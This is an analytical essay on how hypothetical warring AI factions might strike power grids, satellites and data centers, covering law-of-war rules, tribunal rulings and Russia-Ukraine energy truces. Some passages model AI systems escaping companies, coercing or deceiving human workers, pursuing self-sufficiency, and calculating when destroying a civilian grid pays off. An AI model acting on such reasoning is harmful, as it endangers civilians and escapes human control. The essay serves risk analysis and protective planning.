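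These deaths would mostly result from losing location data. The effect of lost timing on emergency radios could be more serious, but Flytkjær and Sabri list the cost for the radio system used by British emergency crews as unknown. The timing errors of 2016 and 2019 are not known to have killed anyone, though both were brief and affected only some equipment.

Losing satellite timing, like a cable cut, would probably be much less deadly than a long power cut, but more dangerous if it happened during one, when a phone network with drifting clocks may also be running out of battery power.

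### Would the threat of debris deter an AI faction?

A country that fills an orbit with debris endangers its own satellites, which gives it a reason to hold back. That reason is weaker for a country with few satellites. The United States has by far the most satellites and depends on them most, as the RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) notes. Growing dependence gives adversaries more reason to interfere.

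Some AI factions might depend on satellites even less than America's rivals do. A faction with its data centers in one region could connect them by fiber and keep time with its own atomic clocks. Google's data centers have used atomic clocks alongside GPS for years. Such a faction could fill low orbit with debris without much harm to its own computing, but people would lose satellite internet, weather observations and some of their ability to detect disasters.

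Other factions would have a lot to lose. SpaceX owns both Starlink and the Colossus data centers, so a faction that controlled the company's systems might depend heavily on satellites in low orbit. Several companies also want to put data centers in space. Even a faction with all its computers on the ground might want satellites to find its rival's data centers and watch for attacks.

A faction's time horizon could matter as much as its dependence on satellites. A faction that expected to win or lose within weeks would have little reason to care about debris that did most of its damage decades later. One that expected to survive for centuries and expand into space might value clean orbits more than any human government does.

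Dependence has not always restrained people either. Russia carried out its 2021 anti-satellite test while its own cosmonauts were in orbit nearby. Yet no country is known to have destroyed another's satellite in war, perhaps partly because jamming can block an enemy's signal without leaving debris. An AI faction could choose jamming for purely practical reasons, but it would have to keep jamming for as long as it wanted the signal blocked, and everyone nearby would lose the signal too.

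## The law of war on infrastructure that civilians share

Power stations, cables and satellites often serve soldiers and civilians at once. The law of war allows an attack on them only if it meets several conditions. The main text is Additional Protocol I, which was added in 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but its central rules also bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states.

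### The tests in order

Article 52 lets armed forces attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Every other object is civilian. In the text that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes, an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a home, a school or another normally civilian object for military action must presume that it is not.

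The proportionality rule in Article 51 forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 requires planners to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose loss endangers civilians least.

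The term "dual-use object," often applied to power stations and data centers, has no legal force of its own, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*. Just Security's July 2026 legal primer, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, explains that a power plant supplying a command post can be a military objective even if civilians use nearly all its output. It adds that attackers must judge each object separately, so they cannot declare a country's whole energy sector a target.

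### One power station with three customers

Suppose a station supplies 400 megawatts. An army base takes 20, a data center 100, and a city with a hospital the remaining 280.

The base uses only 5 percent of the station's power, but that is enough for the station to make an effective contribution to military action. If the army left and did not plan to return, the station would become civilian again unless the data center was also being used for military work.

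The military advantage of destroying the power station depends on what the base would lose. If the base runs an air defense radar with no backup supply, cutting the power would help the attacker immediately. If it has generators and a month's fuel, and the attacker needs it out of action only this week, destroying the station might achieve nothing.

The expected civilian harm might be modest if engineers could restore power within a day and the hospital had three days of fuel. But if the attack destroyed a transformer that took two years to replace, the hospital could run out of fuel and the city could lose its water. The same military gain might not justify that harm. The Protocol provides no formula for weighing military advantage against lives, so two honest commanders could reach different answers.

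Finally, the attacker must look for a less harmful method. Cutting only the line to the base would leave the other 380 megawatts flowing, and the law would require this method if it were feasible and equally effective. Likewise, an attacker whose target was the data center would have to consider striking that building instead of blacking out a city, provided the building was a military objective.

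### Water, dams and nuclear plants

Article 54 gives extra protection to things civilians need to survive, such as food and drinking water installations. It forbids attacks meant to deny them to civilians or the enemy. The ban doesn't cover supplies that feed only soldiers or objects used in direct support of military action. But an attack on objects in the second group is still unlawful if it would probably leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move.

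Electricity is not among the listed examples, though the list is open-ended. Armed Groups and International Law's *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare* (2026) argues that power grids increasingly belong with the infrastructure that gives people access to food and water. Even if courts accepted this reading, a faction that cut the power to stop a rival's computers might not be acting for the purpose of denying anyone water. Deaths from the loss of water would then be considered mainly under the proportionality rule.

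Article 56 of Additional Protocol I protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. The article also protects military objectives close to such a plant, so a data center next to a reactor could be off limits if a strike on it might damage the reactor. For countries outside the Protocol, customary law requires only that they take particular care in such attacks.

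The table separates the settled rules from the main disputes.

| Question | Settled | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| What may armed forces attack? | Only military objectives | Whether an object qualifies because it helps pay for the war |
| Does civilian use protect an object? | Not by itself | Whether civilians' loss of its use counts in proportionality |
| Do indirect effects count? | Foreseeable deaths and injuries do | How far ahead to look, and whether a lost service counts if nobody is hurt |
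| Does the law protect data? | Servers and buildings are objects | Whether data is an object too |
| Whom do the rules bind? | States, organized armed groups and individuals | Whether they could ever bind an AI system |

### Industry that pays for a war

A factory that makes shells is plainly a military objective. The United States goes further and counts objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can include oil exports whose proceeds pay for weapons. A well-known precedent from the American Civil War is the Union's destruction of raw cotton, which had no use as a weapon but was the Confederacy's chief export.

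Most states and experts reject this view, because almost any business that pays taxes helps sustain a war. According to Hathaway and colleagues, groups of experts writing manuals on naval, air and cyber warfare all considered and rejected it. New Zealand's military manual once allowed attacks on economic targets that supported enemy operations indirectly, but the 2017 edition dropped the passage.

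The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) defends the American position as narrower than critics suppose. On its account, an attacker must trace a link from the particular facility to actual military operations, and each extra step between them weakens the case. The dispute is therefore partly about evidence, and money is hard to trace. A government that loses oil revenue can borrow more or cut pensions instead of cutting its army's budget, so an attacker would rarely know in advance that the army would lose funding.

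The dispute also matters for data centers. Under the majority view, a data center that does no military work would not be a lawful target merely because its owner spends the income from it on drones. If it guided the drones, it would almost certainly be a lawful target.

### How far ahead an attacker must look

If cutting the power would foreseeably stop hospital treatment or water purification, an attacker must count the resulting deaths and illnesses as well as the people an explosion would kill. Just Security treats this as beyond dispute. Lawyers call such indirect effects "reverberating effects."

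There is no agreement on how far an attacker must trace the indirect harm from an attack. An attacker can easily foresee that a hospital will run out of generator fuel after three days, but it is much harder to foresee a death four months later from an infection that spread because a waterworks could not get a spare pump. Whether such deaths count can decide whether an attack is lawful, because they can far outnumber the deaths of civilians killed directly, as Daponte estimated for Iraq. Planners who can read that research have less excuse for calling such deaths unforeseeable than planners had in 1991.

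The United States and Israel hold that once a power station is a military objective, damage to it does not count as civilian damage. The ICRC and many lawyers would still count the loss of its civilian functions. Both sides would count foreseeable deaths in a hospital that loses power, so they differ most over hardship that injures no one, such as months of closed schools.

Judging strikes one at a time can also hide harm. Suppose a city has ten substations and can manage with any seven. Destroying three would cause no blackout, so an attacker might record no expected harm from each strike, although together the three strikes would leave the city one strike away from losing power. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* recommends that states weigh this "cumulative harm" over a whole campaign. Influential states have not accepted this proposal for clarifying the law.

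### What courts and investigators have decided

Few tribunals have ruled on attacks against power supplies. In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia not to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, because the law was unclear on some points and investigators were unlikely to find usable evidence on others. The committee relied heavily on NATO's public statements. It looked most closely at attacks on a train, a refugee convoy, a television station, the Chinese embassy and a village. None of these was an attack on the power grid, so the review is not a precedent for calling the blackouts that the bombing caused lawful or unlawful.

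Ethiopian aircraft bombed the Hirgigo power station on May 28, 2000, while engineers were still testing it. Eritrea and Ethiopia later created the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission to settle claims from their war of 1998 to 2000. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Western Front, Aerial Bombardment and Related Claims* (2005), a majority of the Commission found that the station was a military objective and the bombing lawful.

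The majority relied partly on the station's economic importance to Eritrea and reasoned that a military advantage could include "effective pressure to end an armed conflict." *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's Interpretation of the Rules* (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025) challenges the decision. An objection published in Just Security is that an attack meant to push an enemy to negotiate offers a political advantage, not a military one. The objection is strong because, if pressure were enough, a blackout would be easier to justify the more it harmed civilians. The award binds only Eritrea and Ethiopia, but it is one of the few decisions an attacker could cite.

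The International Criminal Court has taken a stricter line on attacks in Ukraine. In March 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov. In June they issued two more, for Sergei Shoigu, the defense minister during the first winter of strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the head of the armed forces. All four cases concern attacks on power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023, according to Global Rift.

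The war crime charges cover both civilian and military targets. One is directing attacks at civilian objects, and the other is causing excessive incidental harm, which applies to any installations that qualified as military objectives. The judges also found grounds for a charge of crimes against humanity, which are grave abuses committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime, and no trial has yet tested these findings.

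In March 2023 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine said the attacks on the grid "may amount to crimes against humanity," according to Global Issues' *Russia’s energy grid attacks, torture in Ukraine, could be crimes against humanity* (2023). By October 2026 it had concluded that they did. The UN says the Commission found that commanders knew civilians could not do without the heating plants being targeted, and that it was state policy to deprive people of electricity and make them suffer.

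Russia says it strikes only military targets or ones that serve Ukraine's forces, ABC News reports. The Commission rejected that defense because of the attacks' wide geographic spread, their effects on people over time and the civilian use of some targets, according to a passage quoted by deHahn. The last reason is the weakest, since a power station with civilian customers can still be a military objective. The Commission's case is more persuasive for plants that heat apartment blocks, and for a campaign that continued winter after winter after its effects were obvious. But the Commission is not a court, so its findings are not convictions.

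### Competing readings of the data center strikes

Iran justified its March 2026 attacks on Amazon data centers by saying that they supported US forces. The Pentagon has a large cloud contract with Amazon, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that a contract with the company does not show whether the military uses a particular data center. Iran needed evidence that an enemy military was using the data centers it attacked, or was going to.

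No public evidence shows that the data centers attacked in the Gulf were supporting US forces. The United States normally requires cloud companies to keep its military data inside the country, unless the data is on a Pentagon site or an official has approved an exception. Its forces might still run AI models in the Gulf, because nearby computers respond faster. Iranian state television described the attacks as a way "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law of war requires an attacker to establish that role before it strikes.

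The Just Security article reaches no verdict on the strikes, citing uncertainty about what Iran knew. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, calls them likely war crimes. It adds that even if the data centers were doing military work, a missile that cannot separate military servers from civilian ones risks being indiscriminate.

Their first point is stronger. The public evidence suggests that Iran acted on a guess, although secret intelligence could change that. The second point goes beyond the prevailing view, which treats a building in military use as a single military objective. A missile aimed at that building has a specific target, so the lawfulness of the strike would depend mostly on whether the civilian harm was excessive.

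Backups complicate the comparison between military advantage and civilian harm. If an army keeps copies of a targeting database in three data centers and an enemy destroys one, the army can carry on with the other two. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that backups should not affect whether the strike offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that the advantage exists but considers it small, so it could justify only limited civilian harm. An attacker that planned to destroy all three sites could claim a much larger advantage, but it would also have to count the civilian harm from all three.

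Lawyers also disagree about what counts as harm. The two views on dual-use objects differ over whether wrecked civilian servers in a targeted building count. Another dispute is whether data is an object. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it was not, because nobody can see or touch it. Others reply that erasing a hospital's records can do more damage than smashing a few of its computers. If data is not an object, the permanent loss of Amazon customers' files would not count by itself. Deaths that foreseeably followed from missing records would still count, but inconvenience, such as trouble opening a banking app, would not.

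Whether data is an object under the law of war would also matter if one AI faction deleted another's models. If it is, a model that plans attacks could be a military objective, while one that runs a hospital's pharmacy would be protected. If it is not, only the deletion's physical consequences would count legally.

Ukraine called its October strikes on Yandex and Sberbank a response to Russian attacks. That cannot make them lawful, because both countries belong to the Protocol, which bans reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each site was in military use or soon would be. Wanting to slow Russian AI in general would not be enough without evidence that the military was going to use what the computers there produced.

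Article 58 also requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from civilians and protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers conclude that states must physically separate military data centers from civilian ones. Weaker alternatives described in Just Security include keeping military work out of centers that hold health or banking data. South Korea built a separate data center for its defense ministry, and when North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

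Owners of damaged infrastructure probably have no claim against the attacker if the strike was lawful. Abuwasel cites a 1923 ruling on telegraph cables that the US Navy had cut during its war with Spain. The British owner sought compensation, and the tribunal refused because the cables had carried Spanish government messages.

### Attacks that no person ordered

The Protocol addresses "the Parties to the conflict," and UNIDIR notes that states remain the main subjects of this body of law. That law's customary rules also bind organized armed groups, such as rebel armies. Criminal law applies to individuals, but the International Criminal Court can try only human beings, and prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge.

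An AI faction acting alone is none of these. Lawyers developed the category of organized armed group for groups of people with commanders who can discipline them, and no court has applied it to software, though someone might argue that an AI faction resembles such a group. Legal debate over the 2026 strikes has concerned attacks by states, so any legal answer about an attack that nobody ordered has to rest on analogy.

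Responsibility is easiest to assign when an army has put the AI system into service. If the system blacked out a city without orders, the state would probably be responsible, as it would be for its other weapons and forces. Convicting a person would be harder. A commander who knew the system was likely to hit a waterworks might be guilty of a crime, but one who had no reason to expect it probably would not be.

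A system that had escaped from a company would leave a larger gap in accountability. If no human intended the attack, there might be no war crime. The company's home country would be responsible if it had directed or controlled the system, or later adopted the attack as its own. It might also be at fault for failing to stop a known danger on its territory from harming another country, though lawyers disagree about how much a country must do to prevent such harm. If courts were still operating, victims could sue the developer for negligence under national law.

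People who carried out a faction's plans could be prosecuted. An engineer who knowingly cut power to a hospital, for example, could be charged under national law, and possibly with a war crime if the act was part of an armed conflict. The Court's limited defense of superior orders covers orders from a government or from a military or civilian superior, and an AI system is not clearly either. An engineer would probably have committed no crime if the system had tricked them into believing the power line was already dead.

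## Would shared dependence restrain AI factions?

An AI faction that ignored the law of war might still limit its attacks out of self-interest. If it needed the same grid, chip factories and workers as its rival, destroying them would hurt both sides. This shared dependence probably gives people some protection today. But a faction can gain an advantage by destroying something it needs, as long as its rival needs it more.

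### How long AI will need people

AI Impacts makes the case for restraint in an essay about AI and humanity, arguing that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and build the chips. Much of what chip engineers know isn't in any textbook. They learn it on the job, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

The AI could try to master this work first. To be sure it had succeeded, it would have to run real factories and power stations by itself, which people would notice much more easily than a hidden goal. It could also persuade or force the experts to work for it, but they are spread across many companies and countries. One reader commented that the essay misses obvious ways around these problems because it doesn't consider them from the point of view of an AI trying to solve them. The objection has some force, since an AI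 could, for example, stockpile parts and keep running on its existing chips for several years.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future, and it leaves out rival AIs. A faction that expects its enemy to destroy it next month has little reason to worry about running out of chips in five years.

Forecasts of when AI could do without human workers differ by decades. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within 5 to 10 years an AI population could survive and grow without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, debates that forecast with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

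Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, and expects the software to improve quickly. Lee points to clumsy hands and parts that wear out too soon, and expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines will take 10 to 20 years. Lee also imagines every chip worker vanishing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those workers' knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by experiment.

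Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Even 50 million would be less than 1 percent of humanity, though those workers rely on many others for food and medical care. A faction that protected only the people it needed would have little reason to protect the old and the sick, who are usually the first to die in a power cut. Cotra warns that if the number needed fell to a few thousand, willing or coerced helpers might be enough to sustain AI.

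### When one side depends more

Suppose factions A and B each have 1 unit of compute. A runs 20 percent of its compute on the shared grid and the rest on private power, while B runs 80 percent on the grid. If A destroys the grid, it loses a fifth of its compute but then has four times as much as B (0.8 units compared with 0.2). The table compares this with other cases.

| A's share on the grid | B's share on the grid | A has left | B has left | Result |
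|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Still equal |
| 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | A is four times as strong |
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | A is five times as strong |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | Still equal |

Whether A gains overall depends on whether the grid can be repaired. Assume each faction's chance of winning equals its share of the working compute, and the winner takes everything. If A spares the grid, it has an even chance of winning 2 units, so it can expect 1 unit on average. Destroying the grid raises its chance to 80 percent. If the winner can then repair the grid, the prize is still 2 units, and A can expect 1.6. If the damage is permanent, only 1 unit remains, and A can expect 0.8.

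On these numbers, A would attack a grid it expected to repair and spare one it expected to lose for good. But A probably cares about more than compute. A faction that would not survive defeat might accept permanent damage to improve its odds of winning.

Fear of retaliation could deter A from attacking. If B could knock out three-quarters of A's private power in response, each would have 0.2 units left, and A would have given up most of its compute for no advantage. B would have to prepare that response in advance, since it would have only a fifth of its computers left to carry it out.

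B could also build its own power plants, which would make it safer once they were finished but might provoke an attack before then. According to Goldstein, a side that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to fight while it still has one. One of his examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The same reasoning would apply to faction A while B was building its plants.

### Energy truces between Russia and Ukraine

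Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly discussed sparing each other's energy supplies. They do not depend on a shared grid, so their truces mainly test whether fear of retaliation can restrain two enemies.

In March 2025, Russian President Vladimir Putin agreed in a phone call with US President Donald Trump to halt attacks on energy infrastructure for 30 days, and Ukraine accepted. The Kremlin's list of protected sites included power plants, substations, refineries and pipelines. Each side soon accused the other of violations, and Russia let the truce lapse in April. Atlantic Council's *Trump’s energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin’s war machine* argued at the outset that the timing favored Russia. The pause began in spring, when Ukrainians were about to need less heating.

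The next attempt at an energy truce came during freezing weather in January 2026, when Russia reportedly agreed to stop its attacks for a week. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, doubted that this was a real concession (Stezhensky, 2026, *ISW warns Russia’s energy truce could allow missile stockpiling*). On February 2, Trump told reporters that Putin had agreed to a pause. Hours later, Russia launched its largest missile and drone attack of the year so far, causing mass blackouts (FDD, 2026, *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce*).

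It is unclear whether Russia had held back at all. PRIO's *‘Energy truce’ could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* notes that Russia usually follows a massive attack with five or six days of lighter ones, and that the truce fitted this pattern. ISW, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, concluded that Russia had used the pause to stockpile missiles while hitting transport and supply targets instead. In the middle of the truce, the damaged grid also broke down without a new attack, causing a major blackout.

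Two further announcements in autumn 2026 produced even less. Trump claimed on September 14 that both countries had agreed not to hit each other's energy sites, and on October 11 that an "energy ceasefire" had begun. According to Kullab's *Kyiv says Russian strikes on energy facilities continue despite Trump's 'energy ceasefire'* (2026), nothing came of the first claim, and Ukrainian officials reported new strikes within a day of the second. Reuters' *Ukraine Will Stop Hitting Refineries if Russia Halts Energy Attacks, Zelensky Says* (2026) reports that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had offered to stop attacking Russian refineries if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system. *Russia’s Answer to Trump’s Energy Ceasefire?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, counts 76 Russian strikes on energy sites in one week.

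Peace talks opened in Abu Dhabi on November 10. Russia had attacked five major substations overnight, according to The Straits Times' *Russia pounds Ukraine's power grid as talks open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). 24 Канал reported that Zelensky said afterward that the Russian delegation had refused to discuss an energy truce because it had no mandate.

ISW believes that Russia rejected an energy truce in October so that it could keep up the pressure on Ukraine before winter, according to NV's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026). If that is right, the failure resembles the case of A and B. Each country could hurt the other, but Russia expected to do more harm than it suffered. The local ceasefires for repairs near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2025 worked better, and both countries had reason to fear the same accident there. One war is a small sample, though, and the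 two sides distrusted each other for many other reasons.

Atalan (2026) argues in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that a truce can hold only if it has a narrow list of sites, independent checks by satellite and graduated responses to violations. AI factions might find such a list easy to draw up, but satellite checks would be harder if the factions were also attacking each other's satellites.

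### Limits that both sides can recognize

Even enemies who want to limit a war have to agree on where to stop. Goldstein presents this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both do best when both choose limited war, but with these values a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

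Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often settle on limits so obvious that neither has to propose them, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that too few limits would be obvious to both AIs and humans.

It is unclear whether the argument extends to war between AIs. Two AI factions would resemble each other more than either resembled humanity, which might help them find limits, though perhaps only ones that protected AIs. But factions trained on human writing would also know the laws of war. They might adopt an existing rule, such as the protection of waterworks, as a convenient limit even if they did not care about the people who depended on the water.

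### What separation would change

If a data center had its own power supply, an enemy could shut it down with much less harm to civilians. But the AI inside would also have less reason to keep the public grid running. Few sites can be fully independent today, since most still share fuel, water or staff with the public.

If both factions stopped drawing power from the grid, neither would gain an advantage in compute by destroying it, so the grid might be safe. But it would have no protector if a faction wanted its fuel or transformers, or wanted to hurt people who were helping a rival.

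The greatest danger in the table comes when only one faction has stopped relying on the grid, because that faction can destroy it without harming itself. The world could easily pass through this stage, since some AI companies are building private power plants years ahead of others. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory to make AIs and humans more alike. That might create a clear boundary, but an AI with separate land and power would have less to lose from damage on the human side.

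For the next few years, separating AI's power supply from the public grid probably helps people more than it endangers them. An AI with private power would still need human workers and chip factories, so it would keep much of its stake in human society. That would stop being true as AI approached self-sufficiency. Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people AI depends on and track the number over time, which would give some warning of the change.

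### Protecting people whether or not factions hold back

Some precautions, such as stocking spare transformers, would help people in a storm as well as in a war, so they would be worth having even if AI factions never fought. Transformers cost up to $10 million each, so a hundred would cost no more than $1 billion, or about half a percent of what Amazon has committed to investing in 2026. But utilities would have to order them years before a war.

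More repair crews would help too. In the earlier example of a grid under steady attack, doubling the repair rate from 5 to 10 percent a month would raise the share of working equipment from a third to a half. But crews cannot keep up with every campaign. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repeat strikes have damaged equipment before crews could finish repairing it.

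When utilities repair a grid after an attack, they could reconnect homes first and leave the data centers of the attacker's rival off. This could give the attacker less reason to strike again, but only if it could check that the data centers were off.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities. To protect residents' electricity, planners would also need to give each site its own connection to the transmission network, so that losing it would not cut off a town. That is much easier to arrange before construction than afterward.

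Backup power for water is cheap to run. A waterworks typically uses about half a kilowatt-hour to treat and pump a cubic meter of water. At 300 liters per person, 100,000 people need 30,000 cubic meters a day, which takes 15,000 kilowatt-hours. Generators with 40 percent efficiency would burn about 3,750 liters of diesel a day. Two weeks' fuel would fill about one and a half tanker trucks and, even at $2 a liter, would cost about $1 per resident. The generators and tanks would cost more, and sewage pumps would need power too.

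The Texas freeze of 2021 suggests that this could save lives, since deaths in nursing homes rose most clearly where both power and water had failed. Hospitals usually have generators, but they need enough stored fuel to last until deliveries resume. An attacker that only wants to stop computers has a reason to strike harder if data centers have backup power, but not if hospitals do. Hospital staff should be able to run the generators by hand, in case a faction controls the software or wants the fuel for its own servers.
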